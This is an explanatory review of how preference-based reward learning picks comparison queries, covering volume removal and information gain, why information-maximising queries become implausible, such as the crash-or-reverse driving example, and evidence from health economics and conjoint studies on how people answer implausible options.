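# Using prior knowledge to generate realistic preference queries in reward learning

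## How a reward is learned from comparisons, and what makes a query realistic

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program infers what a person wants from their behaviour or judgements. It produces a reward function, a formula that scores every possible behaviour, and a robot or simulated vehicle can then search for the behaviour with the highest score. Writing this formula by hand is hard. Demonstrating the behaviour can also be hard, since few people can steer a robot arm with seven joints through a good movement, and so can rating a movement with a number. But most people can watch two movements and tell which they prefer.

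Preference-based reward learning relies on that ability. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) had the program generate pairs of motions and choose each new pair based on the answers so far. These pairs can be very strange. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) shows one from a driving simulation, in which a person must choose between a car that repeatedly crashes into another vehicle and one that leaves the road and starts to reverse. By the program's standard, this is a good question, but hardly any driver will ever face that choice.

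### One comparison from start to finish

Take an air taxi coming in to land. A trajectory is the record of one approach: the aircraft's state at each moment (height, vertical speed, ground speed) and its action there (an acceleration). A designer reduces the record to a few features, which are measured properties of the trajectory. Two will do here: how jerky the ride is, and how fast the aircraft still moves close to the ground. Both count against a landing, so both enter with a minus sign. If Φ(ξ) stands for the list of feature values of a trajectory ξ, the reward is a weighted sum:

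R(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ) = w₁Φ₁(ξ) + w₂Φ₂(ξ)

The reward weights w set how much each feature counts, and they are all the program has to learn. *Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences* (Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer, 2019) used a similar reward to model how air taxis will land, at a time when no fleet was flying to supply data.

A query puts two trajectories, A and B, before the person and asks for the better one. People slip, and they waver when the options are close, so the program needs a response model: the probability of each answer, given the weights and the query. The usual choice is the logistic model, which statisticians also know as the Bradley–Terry model:

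P(A | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(A) − R(B)]))

If the two rewards are equal, either answer is equally likely. If A's reward is one unit higher, A has a 73 per cent chance of being chosen, and if it is three units higher, the chance is 95 per cent.

What the program has learned about w so far takes the form of a probability distribution over possible weights, the prior before an answer and the posterior after it. Bayes' rule turns one into the other:

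P(w | answer) ∝ P(answer | w) × P(w)

Suppose only two weight vectors are possible, each with a prior probability of one half. The person cares mostly about a smooth ride if the weights are (0.8, 0.2), and mostly about a slow touchdown if they are (0.2, 0.8). Trajectory A glides in smoothly but fast, with feature values (−1, −3). Trajectory B brakes in bursts and arrives more slowly, with feature values (−3, −2). The person picks B.

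| Reward weights | R(A) | R(B) | Chance of answering B | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2), smooth ride | −1.4 | −2.8 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| (0.2, 0.8), slow touchdown | −2.6 | −2.2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The last column is calculated as 0.60 × 0.5 / (0.60 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.5) = 0.75. The answer made the slow-touchdown hypothesis three times as likely as the smooth-ride hypothesis, and a second choice of B on a similar pair would make it nine times as likely. The smooth-ride hypothesis keeps some probability after each answer because a person with those weights would still pick B one time in five.

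In practice, weight vectors form a continuum, so programs approximate the distribution over them with a large random sample. They also have to fix a scale, because doubling every weight doesn't change the order of preference. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, therefore keep the length of w at or below one. They also point out that an answer depends on the two trajectories only through the difference between their features, here (2, −1), so a pair of graceful approaches and a pair of wrecks lead to the same update if each pair differs by that amount. Nothing in the mathematics distinguishes the two pairs unless some feature measures plausibility.

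A linear reward is convenient but not necessary. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes how to run the same loop when the reward is a neural network with many parameters. The linear version is still common in robotics. For example, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, start from a weighted sum and a Bradley–Terry response model.

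### Why the program chooses its questions

Each answer provides very little information. It has only two possible values, so it can resolve at most one bit of uncertainty, the amount in a fair coin toss. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), a paper on a software library for this kind of learning, illustrates this limit with a person's choice between a car that speeds up at an intersection and one that slows down.

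A query usually yields less than one bit. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) calculate the expected yield by starting with the program's uncertainty about the answer and subtracting the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the person's weights. The remaining uncertainty comes from the person's own inconsistency. A query yields the full bit only if both answers look equally likely beforehand and the person's weights, whatever they are, would fully determine the answer. For the two landings above, the expected yield is about 0.97 − 0.84, or roughly an eighth of a bit. Singling out one weight vector from a thousand equally likely ones takes about ten bits, which would require ten perfect queries or about eighty as informative as the landing query.

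Bıyık (2022) explains in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* that demonstrations give more information than comparisons, because a demonstration attaches an action to every state along the way, whereas a comparison reveals only which of two whole trajectories a person prefers. People lose patience with questions long before the program is certain of the reward, so the program ranks possible queries by an acquisition function, a score for how useful each would be, and asks the highest-scoring one. The most common score is information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty about the reward weights. Planning an ideal series of questions is computationally intractable, so in practice programs choose the best next question, update on the answer, and repeat. In their driving simulation, Sadigh and colleagues found that choosing queries actively, using a related score, reached the desired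 reward faster than approaches without active choice.

None of this measures whether the trajectories make sense. Katz and colleagues write that such objectives give no direct incentive for realistic queries, and they use the crashing car as an example.

### Four meanings of "realistic"

Researchers use the word for at least four properties, and a trajectory can have one of them without the others.

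The most basic requirement for a realistic query is that its trajectories are physically possible. Biyik and colleagues count a trajectory as feasible if it satisfies the system's dynamics, the equations that give the next state from the present state and action. Sadigh and colleagues had already imposed the same requirement on their queries. It rules out a car that teleports but little else, since a car that leaves the road and reverses still satisfies the simulator's equations of motion.

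In a stricter sense, a trajectory is realistic to the degree that it is likely under a statistical model fitted to real trajectories. *Learning Probabilistic Trajectory Models of Aircraft in Terminal Airspace from Position Data* (Barratt, Kochenderfer and Boyd, 2018) fits such a model to flights near airports. The model generates a flight by picking a cluster of similar recorded flights, taking the cluster's average path and adding random deviations of the kind found in it. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023) describes a public contest in simulating other road users and defines realism as a match with the full distribution of human behaviour. The contest scores entries by the likelihood they assign to the driving recorded in Waymo's logs.

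A trajectory that is probable in this sense may still be physically impossible. The contest enforces no model of motion, according to *Multiverse Transformer* (2023), the report on the winning entry, so a simulated car can move in ways that no real car could. Murad and Ruocco (2025), in *Synthetic Aircraft Trajectory Generation Using Time-Based VQ-VAE*, found a similar problem when they generated flights from Amsterdam to Milan. As a group, the generated flights closely matched the statistics of real ones, but a few moved at implausibly high speeds. To test flyability separately, they fed each generated flight to an air-traffic simulator, which flew the nearest path its physics allowed, and measured the gap between the two. Nearly 80 per cent of flights came very close in the shape of the path, but measures that account for timing showed large discrepancies almost everywhere.

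A realistic trajectory can also be improbable under a learned model. Larsen, Ruocco and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Land Anywhere*, trained generative models on landings at Zürich and adapted them to Dublin. Their best type of model reproduced the busy corridors east of Dublin with a modest amount of local data. It was still weak on rare approaches, such as those from the south-west, even after training on all the available Dublin data. A filter that admits only trajectories to which such a model assigns high probability could therefore reject approaches that pilots have flown.

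Competence at the known task is a separate criterion. Before anyone is asked about comfort or touchdown speed, everyone agrees that an aircraft should land intact, and a competent trajectory does so. Competence can be checked without a record of past behaviour, which matters for air taxis because no record existed. Katz and colleagues aim for competence in their driving queries by showing only trajectories that do well under some candidate reward. A competent trajectory may still look odd. In early tests of the landing model, Katz and colleagues saw aircraft slow down so much that they began to fly backwards, which does not rule out a landing.

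The person who answers a query judges its plausibility by eye. In the air-taxi study by Katz and colleagues, the expert sees plots of landings flown under two candidate rewards and picks the set that appears more realistic. A path can look realistic on a screen even if it requires an acceleration that no airframe would survive. The expert's judgment still matters for preference learning because it supplies the data. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) warn that queries chosen only for information can be incomprehensible to the user and also unlikely to occur once the system is in use. The first problem threatens the quality of the answer, while the second may produce a good answer about a situation that never arises.

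### Where knowledge of the task can enter

Designers who know something about the task can build that knowledge into the form of the reward. They may fix some weights, or only their signs, and learn the rest from the answers. The landing study, for instance, did not learn the reward for touching down from answers. Designers can also put their knowledge into the prior, so that some weight vectors start out more probable than others. Such priors commonly come from demonstrations, which the library described by Bıyık and colleagues accepts for this purpose. Merker and colleagues use a prior that is narrow over features that earlier teaching covered well and flat over those it neglected, so the questions with the highest information gain concern the neglected features. In simulation, this beat the standard starting point by up to 30.8 per cent when there were few queries.

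Prior knowledge can also determine which trajectories are available to compare. The procedure that produces them is called the trajectory generator. It may be a planner that works out the best landing for given weights, or a model fitted to past flights. Many programs instead search a candidate set, which is a stock of trajectories prepared beforehand. Merker and colleagues prepared 50,000 movements of a robot arm by joining random start and goal positions and bending each path smoothly, so a person answering queries does not have to watch erratic movements. However, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *CRED* that fixed sets limit the diversity of queries and often fail to contain an informative comparison. Their own method generates new trajectories in newly designed environments.

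The remaining place to make queries realistic is the acquisition function. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost from the information gain of each query, and they suggest that the cost could reflect how long the person needs to answer or how hard the question is to interpret. Reddy and colleagues add a term with an adjustable weight that rewards trajectories for being probable under a learned model. If the weight is zero, trajectories need not be realistic, but a high weight rules out the unusual cases that would have taught the program most.

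The effect of wrong prior knowledge depends on where it enters. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a weight vector with a prior probability of zero stays at zero however many answers are collected. Similarly, no answer can give weight to a feature that the reward leaves out. Restricting the trajectories rules out no weight vector, but it can make two of them impossible to tell apart, for example if every landing in the stock of trajectories is so gentle that both vectors predict the same answers.

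## Why maximising information produces implausible behaviour

Robotics research often uses two acquisition functions, volume removal and information gain. Researchers adopted information gain to fix a flaw in volume removal. Both functions depend on a trajectory only through its effect on the probabilities of the answers.

### Volume removal

Sadigh and colleagues chose their driving queries by volume removal. The "volume" is the total probability held by the distribution over reward weights, which is one before the person answers. Bayes' rule multiplies the density at each weight vector by the probability of the answer given that vector. These factors are below one, so the total shrinks. A program would normally rescale the result to sum to one again, but here the amount lost serves as the measure of progress. If the person picks A, the loss is

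E[1 − P(A | w)]

where E is the average over the current distribution of w. The program can't know in advance which answer it will get, so it assumes the less helpful one and searches for the query with the highest value of

min{ E[1 − P(A | w)], E[1 − P(B | w)] }

No formula gives these averages directly. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, the doctoral thesis that sets out the method in full, estimates them from M weight vectors sampled from the current distribution:

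E[1 − P(A | w)] ≈ (1/M) Σᵢ [1 − P(A | wᵢ)]

The estimate changes smoothly with the car's steering and acceleration, so an optimiser can adjust those controls in small steps until the estimate stops rising. The only constraints are that both trajectories obey the system's dynamics and start from the same state, with any other vehicle moving the same way in both.

One minus the average chance of answer A is the predicted chance of answer B, so the score is the predicted probability of the less likely answer. The score is at most one half, which it reaches whenever the program assigns A and B equal probability. Sadigh also shows that averaging over the two answers, instead of assuming the worse one, leads to the same choice of query. For the two landings in the earlier example, the predicted chance of B was 0.40, so that query scores 0.40.

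If the question instead shows two copies of one landing, the person can only guess. Each answer then has a probability of one half under every weight vector, and the score rises to 0.50, even though the answer now reveals nothing about the weights. Bıyık and colleagues proved more generally that with K options to choose from, the expected volume removed can't exceed 1 − 1/K, and that K identical trajectories reach that limit.

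The same flaw undermines the method's performance guarantee. Sadigh's thesis proves that picking one query at a time removes at least a fraction 1 − ε of the volume that the best possible strategy would remove, provided the program may ask ln(1/ε) times as many questions. The proof ignores errors from sampling and imperfect optimisation. But each identical pair halves the density at every weight vector, so ten of them remove 99.9 per cent of the volume and, after rescaling, leave the posterior exactly equal to the prior.

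Volume removal still worked reasonably well in practice, which Bıyık and colleagues attribute to the optimiser's shortcomings. The score has many local optima, points that no small change to the controls can improve. The search often stops at one of these, with a query that scores a little lower than an identical pair but is more informative. Some queries still contain near-identical options. In their example, a household robot that considers every reaching speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely would ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. Participants in their user study saw several volume-removal queries whose options they could not tell apart.

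### Information gain

With H for entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in bits, the information gain of a query is

H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

The second term, which comes from the person's own inconsistency, is what volume removal leaves out. Bıyık and colleagues estimate the difference from the same kind of sample:

(1/M) Σ over answers Σᵢ P(answer | wᵢ) · log₂ [ P(answer | wᵢ) / P̄(answer) ]

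Here P̄(answer) is the average of P(answer | w) over all M sampled vectors. A query scores well if individual weight vectors predict the answer much more sharply than the average does. For identical trajectories, every probability is one half, so every ratio is one and every logarithm is zero. The identical pair then scores zero and moves from the top of the ranking to the bottom. The amount of computation is of the same order as before.

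Adding a third answer, "about equal", also stops identical pairs from being optimal under volume removal. In simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, maximising information gain still led to faster learning than volume removal in all four tasks, with or without the third answer.

The repair deals with empty questions but doesn't prevent strange ones, because either score, like the Bayesian update itself, depends on the trajectories only through their feature difference. In the landing study, Katz and colleagues write that the lack of an incentive for realism is most noticeable when the designers already know a lot about the task, because a fact such as "the aircraft should land" is hard to write into the optimisation.

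Other branches of machine learning can partly avoid implausible queries by favouring typical examples, a criterion known as representativeness. A program that asks people to label photographs, for instance, can favour those typical of its collection. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) explain that they could not use this criterion because the controls of a vehicle or robot vary continuously and they had no prior likelihood for them. Without one, there is no basis for calling a sequence of steering commands typical.

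A query can be informative to the program even when every adult already knows the answer. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) shows a driving query about whether to move forward or backward, and notes that all users would answer it the same way. If the prior gives non-negligible probability to a preference for reversing, the answer still reduces the program's uncertainty, even though the designer could have supplied it without asking a user.

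### The pull towards extreme differences

A small example shows why information gain favours large contrasts. Suppose that only two weight vectors are possible and that they are equally likely. Under the first, trajectory A's reward exceeds B's by s. Under the second, B's exceeds A's by s. With the logistic response model, a person with the first vector picks A with probability σ(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), and a person with the second picks B with the same probability. Before the answer, A and B are equally likely whatever s is, so the program's uncertainty is always one full bit. What remains after subtracting the person's inconsistency is

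information gain = 1 − H(σ(s)) bits

where H(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p.

| Reward difference s | Chance that the person picks the better option | Volume removal | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

Volume removal is the same in every row, so it gives an optimiser no reason to move the trajectories apart or keep them close. Information gain increases with every row. For small s it grows with the square of the difference, so doubling a small difference roughly quadruples the gain. The curve then flattens, and going from s = 4 to s = 8 adds only about an eighth of a bit, but it never falls, so no pair is too extreme to score well.

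A large reward difference requires a large difference in features, and how large depends on what the program has already learned. In the landing example, the two candidates are (0.8, 0.2) for a smooth ride and (0.2, 0.8) for a slow touchdown. To reach s = 2, one landing must be better by 3.3 units on smoothness and worse by 3.3 on touchdown speed. If earlier answers have narrowed the candidates to (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55), the same half bit of information requires a gap of 20 units on each feature. A program that chooses queries only by information gain therefore needs more extreme trajectories as its estimate improves, unless feature values have an upper limit, in which case the search moves towards that limit.

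Large differences can be plausible. Ordinary landings may well differ by three units of smoothness, and a query comparing two such landings would be both informative and realistic. Queries become implausible when the highest-scoring contrast is wider than the range of ordinary behaviour.

Making queries easier to interpret does not solve this either. Bıyık and colleagues tested a cost function that favours queries in which one feature differs much more than all the others, because a person can quickly see what such a query is about. The cost falls as that difference grows, so it can favour more extreme queries.

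### Free controls and fixed pools

How far a query strays from normal behaviour also depends on what the optimiser can change. In the driving simulation that Bıyık and colleagues used, a car receives a steering value and an acceleration value five times per trajectory, so a pair of trajectories has twenty adjustable numbers, besides the starting state. Nothing links successive steering values as a driver's habits would. The score depends only on the feature difference between the two trajectories, so changes to the controls that preserve this difference don't affect the score. A pointless swerve in the optimiser's random starting point can therefore remain in the final query, because removing it would not improve the score.

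In Sadigh's formulation, the optimiser also controls the other car's movements, so it can create both an emergency and the response to it. Bıyık and Sadigh fixed the other agents' actions in their experiments to get more realistic trajectories.

In Sadigh's simulations, free search, which synthesises queries from scratch, brought the learned weights closer to the true ones than searching a discrete set did. It also did better than showing, in a random scenario, the best trajectories for two weight vectors sampled from the current distribution. The simulated user judged every pair by the true reward, however odd the pair looked. Sadigh considers the unusual queries an advantage because they can present moral dilemmas, choices between two undesirable outcomes, which recorded driving rarely contains.

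Later results were less favourable to synthesis. In a 2024 study, Biyik and colleagues found that continuous optimisation failed on two of their tasks, landing a simulated spacecraft and tossing an object into a basket, where choosing from a prepared pool did well. Local optima are a likely cause. Sadigh had already found that synthesis lost its advantage when the program could pick feature differences directly, without finding trajectories to produce them, and noted that discrete search does not get stuck in local optima. Synthesis was also slower, averaging 36 seconds per driving query, compared with about 3 seconds when choosing from the pool in batches.

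However, a pool is only as realistic as the procedure that generates it. Bıyık and colleagues generated 500,000 queries by applying uniformly random actions, which does not resemble how people drive, and the 2024 study did the same. That study argues that the pool needs no successful trajectories, because comparisons between poor ones can reveal the true reward if they cover the feature space well. This is correct if the response model is correct, and it shows that the method depends little on realism beyond physical possibility.

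Choosing the maximum from a large pool also favours its outliers. Bıyık and colleagues scale each feature to a variance of one under random actions. If the features were uncorrelated and roughly normal, the reward difference between two random trajectories would have a standard deviation of 1.4 under any weight vector of length one. A difference beyond 4 would then occur about once in 200 pairs, so half a million pairs would contain more than 2,000 of them.

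*Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) also used volume removal in a driving study, but selected from a pool of 7,000 queries computed from 19 "plausible" reward functions in 40 environments. Every trajectory was optimal for one of those rewards, and the researchers had discarded rewards that, for instance, encouraged the car to crash. The volume removal score still didn't account for plausibility, but the pool contained fewer absurd queries.

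### What the features fail to register

A program sees a trajectory only through its features, and features that work well for ordinary driving can behave oddly outside it. In their driving study, Katz and colleagues measure collision avoidance as

−exp( −[7Δx² + 3Δy²] )

where Δx is the sideways gap between the two cars and Δy the gap along the road. Two cars in exactly the same place score −1, the worst possible value. The lane centres are 0.17 units apart, so two cars driving side by side in neighbouring lanes score −0.82. The feature measures closeness and barely distinguishes contact from an ordinary overtaking manoeuvre. A single brief collision would hardly stand out.

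The speed feature is −(v − 1)², with the target speed set at 1. A car reversing at half the target speed scores −2.25, the same as a car going forward at two and a half times the target. The heading feature depends only on where the car points, so a car that reverses while facing up the road gets the maximum score. In the version that Bıyık and colleagues use, the lane feature decays as exp(−30d²), where d is the distance to the nearest lane centre. It falls from 1 to 0.42 at one lane width and to 0.03 at two. Beyond that, a car on the verge and a car deep in a field score nearly the same.

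Designers can add a feature for each absurd behaviour they think of, so that the reward can penalise it. Basu and colleagues did this for reverse motion. But if the program still has to learn the feature's weight, queries about reversing become informative, and choosing queries for their information alone may produce more reversing.

### The crash-or-reverse query

These pressures help explain the query that Katz and colleagues obtained by maximising information gain in their driving simulation. The person chooses between two paths for a blue car. A red car moves from the right-hand lane to the middle one in the same way in both options. The blue car repeatedly crashes into the red car on one path, and on the other it leaves the road and backs up until it is level with its starting point.

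The program pairs two disastrous drives, rather than a disaster and a sensible drive, because it would learn almost nothing from the second comparison. In this study, Katz and colleagues define every feature so that more is better and allow no negative weights. A sensible drive beats a crash on collision avoidance and loses on nothing, so almost every permitted weight vector predicts the same answer. A useful query must make each option worse than the other in some respect, and a very useful one must make those differences large.

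Suppose two possible drivers are equally likely, one with weights of 0.8 on collision avoidance and 0.2 on lane keeping, and the other with the reverse. One trajectory passes a little too close to the red car, which lowers its first feature by half a unit. The other drifts a little out of its lane, which lowers its second feature by the same amount. The two drivers prefer different trajectories, each by a reward difference of 0.3, and the answer provides 0.016 bits of information. If both faults are ten times as large, the answer provides 0.72 bits, about 45 times as much. A trajectory's features are sums over its time steps, so repeating a fault is an easy way to multiply it, which would account for the *repeated* crashes. Backing away off the road makes the opposite trade-off, keeping the blue car far from the red one but scoring very badly on lane keeping and speed.

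Katz and colleagues acknowledge that the pair is informative about avoiding collisions and staying within the lanes. If the person prefers the car that reverses, weight vectors that put collision avoidance ahead of lane keeping and speed become more probable. People differ on these priorities. Among the ten participants in the 2024 user study by Biyik and colleagues, one preferred collisions to leaving the road, and another regarded some collisions as near misses that were acceptable to maintain speed.

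The answer can't separate the faults bundled in one option. A person who rejects the second car may object to the grass or to the reverse gear, and the program receives the same letter in both cases. The answer also gives no direct information about the choices a driver makes every day, such as how much room to leave when another car changes lanes. Any conclusion about those choices assumes that the weights that explain a choice between two disasters also apply to the small adjustments of normal driving.

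## How people answer comparisons of implausible options

The logistic response model predicts that a driver who cares far more about collisions than about lanes will almost always make the same choice between the crashing car and the reversing car, because the reward difference is so large. Real people's answers may be more random than this, because people can misread a strange trajectory, lose patience with it, or have no settled view on which of two bad outcomes is better. The closest evidence comes from outside robotics, where researchers in handwriting recognition, health economics and political science have had to decide whether to ask people about things that rarely happen.

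### A blur between a 5 and a 7

Around 1990, Eric Baum and Kevin Lang worked on neural networks that learn by membership queries, in which the learner makes up an example and asks which class it belongs to. To find the boundary between two classes, the learner takes one example of each, asks about the point halfway between them, keeps the half in which the label changes, and repeats. Ten correct answers narrow the interval containing the boundary to about a thousandth of its original length.

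Baum and Lang first tried query learning on artificial target networks, which computed a definite label for every example. Query learning was appealing because ordinary training worked poorly on the larger targets. After 150 hours of computing, ordinary training had converged on solutions that fit only 90 per cent of the training data.

The algorithm ran into trouble when people, rather than artificial networks, answered its queries. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997), in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, recount how Lang and Baum applied it to handwritten digits in 1992. A typical query showed a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7. People labeled such images very inconsistently, and the attempt failed.

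Nobody would write the blur, and it also lay near the boundary of a concept. Angluin and colleagues stress the boundary, citing studies in cognitive psychology which found that people are typically inconsistent about where a concept ends. Even a real digit in bad handwriting might have divided the labellers. The episode is therefore good evidence that synthetic queries can be unusable, but it doesn't show how much of the damage came from their being implausible.

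A preference query can be implausible or nearly tied without being both. The household robot's question about 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second is ordinary, but its options are almost tied. The crash-or-reverse query is absurd, but it is far from a tie under most reward weights.

One response to the problem was to let the learner request labels only for examples it has already observed, which became standard in much of active learning. Freund, Seung and colleagues call the older approach the constructive paradigm, because the learner constructs the inputs it asks about. One reason theorists of active learning give for the restriction is that hired labellers have difficulty with synthetic examples. Under the restriction, the learner can no longer ask about any point it likes, and the halving procedure stops working wherever no real example lies near the midpoint. The counterpart in reward learning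 is to choose queries from a candidate set of recorded trajectories.

Angluin and colleagues instead studied learners that tolerate bad answers. In one of their models, a person may say "I don't know", and the final classifier may give that example any label. They reason that if a person can't classify a blurred image, it doesn't matter how the program classifies it. This argument fails for reward learning because the same weights score both a wreck and an ordinary lane change, so a careless answer about the wreck alters how the car changes lanes.

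They also distinguish errors that vary each time a question is asked from errors that persist. If errors are independent, the program can repeat the question and take the majority answer. But a viewer who mistakes a reversing car for one that is parking will probably do so every time, so repeating the question only makes the program more confident in the wrong answer.

### What the study of easy questions measured

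*Asking Easy Questions* is the best-known attempt in reward learning to account for how hard a question is for the person answering it. Bıyık and colleagues consider a question easy if a person with given reward weights would nearly always answer it the same way, which the second term of information gain measures. They tested the idea on simulated users and then on people.

The simulations used 100 random weight vectors on four tasks: driving, tossing an object into a basket, reaching among obstacles with a Fetch robot (a wheeled base with one arm), and controlling an abstract linear system. Simulated users gave far fewer wrong answers to information-gain queries than to volume-removal queries, and slightly fewer than to random queries. The advantage was greatest in the early questions.

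Wrong answers became rarer still when users could reply "about equal". To model this reply, Bıyık and colleagues introduce a smallest perceivable difference δ, which works like a handicap on both options:

P(A | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − [R(A) − R(B)]))

The probability of choosing B has the same form with the rewards swapped, and "about equal" takes the remaining probability. With δ = 1 and two equally good trajectories, the person picks each with probability 0.27 and says "about equal" with probability 0.46. People presumably differ in δ, so the researchers also simulated users with values from 0 to 2, hid these values from the learner, and found that the "about equal" option still helped.

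However, these simulated users, like the one in Sadigh's experiments, judge a pair only by its rewards, so the simulations can't show whether implausibility affects people's answers.

The user study could in principle have done so. Fifteen people took part in the driving and tossing simulations and twelve in the experiment with the physical Fetch robot. Each participant first ranked the features, described in plain language, to encourage consistent answers. They then answered 30 questions in random order, half chosen by volume removal and half by information gain, without knowing which method had produced each one. After each answer, they rated how easy the choice had been on a seven-point scale and said whether they could tell the two options apart.

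Participants found the information-gain questions easier than the volume-removal questions in all three settings (p < 0.005). They also saw fewer pairs that they could not tell apart, and this difference was significant for driving (p < 0.05) and tossing (p < 0.005). At the end of those two tasks, they compared two trajectories, each optimised for the reward learned with one of the methods, and significantly preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05). The researchers left out this comparison for the Fetch robot because optimising its trajectories would have taken too long.

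These results concern near-ties. Both methods used trajectories generated by random actions, and nobody rated how realistic the trajectories looked. The methods differed mainly in how strongly the options contrasted, and two options can contrast strongly even when both are absurd. For example, any viewer can tell a car spinning on the spot in the middle lane from one driving steadily into a field. Deciding which is better is harder, because nobody has practice at ranking such drives. A viewer who finds the choice easy may be relying on something the features leave out, such as whether the driver seems drunk.

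Ratings of ease also don't show that the answers were right. The participants' preference for the final trajectory is stronger evidence that they were, since useless answers are unlikely to have produced a better reward. This preference supports the claim that answers to high-contrast questions are more useful than answers to near-ties. It remains unknown whether plausible questions with the same contrast would have worked even better, and Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is only as good as its model of the person.

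### Implausible patients and candidates

Health economists and political scientists have studied implausibility more directly, using a method very close to preference-based reward learning. In a discrete choice experiment, a person chooses between options described by a list of attributes, and researchers fit a logistic model to many such choices to estimate a weight for each attribute level. Researchers in marketing and political science call a similar design conjoint analysis. Because the attributes vary freely, some combinations are implausible.

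Health researchers face this problem with the EQ-5D-5L, a questionnaire that describes a person's health on five dimensions: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each dimension has five levels of severity, giving 3,125 possible health states. Some seem implausible, such as being unable to walk but having no difficulty with usual activities. An early British valuation project left out such states "to sustain motivation and credibility", and many later researchers used their own judgement to do the same.

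Marten, Mulhern and colleagues (2020), in *Implausible states*, checked that judgement against the reported health of more than 1.6 million patients in England. Every pairing of levels on two dimensions occurred at least once, and the rarest pairings were not always the ones researchers had been excluding. They distinguish rare states from states that respondents find hard to imagine, and point out that only difficulty imagining a state should affect the quality of an answer. A robot designer who filters trajectories by their probability under a learned model removes rare ones, but may leave in many that people find baffling.

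People also disagree about what is implausible. In one Chinese experiment, 890 students each valued about 200 health states on a scale from 0 to 100, and two weeks later they marked the ones they considered implausible. Twenty-nine per cent of the states were marked implausible by more than half of the raters, but none by all of them. Students who found a state implausible valued it only 0.9 points lower on average than those who found it plausible.

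Interviews with 21 of the students were less reassuring than that average. The students described their values for strange states as vague. Some had been unwilling to put effort into imagining the states. Others had looked only at the worst dimension, or had mentally changed the state until it made sense. An experiment can reduce the effect of such habits by averaging over dozens of raters, but a robot that learns from a single person cannot. Marten and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Polish students gave less precise values for states that combined no problems on one dimension with severe problems on another.

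Political scientists obtained the clearest null result in an eye-tracking study of 147 people. Each person chose 60 times between two candidates for office and 60 times between two immigrants seeking residency. Some profiles were odd, such as a medical doctor whose education had ended with an undergraduate degree. Odd combinations of attributes barely changed how much attention people paid to a profile, with effects below 0.04 standard deviations, and did not systematically change how much each attribute counted in the choice.

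The likely explanation is that respondents weighed the attributes one at a time and paid little attention to whether they fitted together. If people judged trajectories this way, odd combinations of features would do little harm, and a weighted sum would describe their preferences well. But a conjoint table lists each attribute on its own line, while a driving clip shows a single scene, and the viewer has to pick out the features. The odd candidates also combined ordinary values in unusual ways, whereas choosing queries for information gain tends to produce extreme values, which the eye-tracking experiment did not test.

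### What it costs to leave implausible options out

Excluding strange options can make the reward weights harder to estimate. Suppose that in nearly every plausible pair of landings, the smoother one is also slower. If the person picks it, their choice doesn't show which quality was responsible. Separating the two weights requires some landings that are smooth but fast, or rough but slow, and a plausibility filter may remove exactly these.

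In the simplest case, with two features and options of nearly equal reward, a correlation ρ between the feature differences multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by

1 / (1 − ρ²)

A correlation of 0.3 raises the variance by a tenth. A correlation of 0.9 raises it more than fivefold, so the program needs more than five times as many answers for the same precision. The number of extra answers a filter requires therefore depends less on how many options it removes than on whether the remaining ones still vary independently.

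Jonker warns that excluding many attribute-level combinations from a choice experiment seriously harms its statistical efficiency. Marten and colleagues describe an Australian simulation in which dropping 45 of the 243 states in an older version of the questionnaire made the design less efficient. The simulation left out any errors people might make because a state is hard to imagine, so it measured the loss of efficiency but not the possible benefit of excluding such states.

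In another experiment, 126 students valued all 243 health states, so researchers could fit a model to a small selection and check its predictions for the rest. They compared selections drawn from all states with selections drawn only from states that occur in real patients or the general population, and repeated each draw 100 times. Values run from 0 for the worst state to 1 for full health.

| States used to fit the model | Typical error on common states | Typical error on rare states |
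|---|---|---|
| 18, common only | 0.056 | 0.063 |
| 18, from all states | 0.055 | 0.043 |
| 54, common only | 0.040 | 0.043 |
| 54, from all states | 0.042 | 0.028 |

Restricting the selection to common states barely improved predictions for common states and made predictions for rare ones clearly worse. The wider coverage from including rare states made up for any noise they added. The students rated descriptions they had read instead of choosing between pairs of behaviours they had watched, but the result still gives reason to doubt that realistic questions are always best, even for realistic cases.

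Excluding implausible options can also change the estimates. Marten and colleagues reanalysed choices by 800 people in the United Kingdom, who had each compared ten pairs out of a set of 120. Each option combined a health state with a length of time spent in it. They re-estimated the weights after dropping about a quarter of the pairs under each of four definitions of implausibility, and compared this with dropping pairs at random. Dropping pairs with implausible states changed the weights more than random deletion, which hardly changed them, but the changes had no consistent direction. Whether extreme trouble with usual activities was rated worse than extreme anxiety or depression depended on the definition used.

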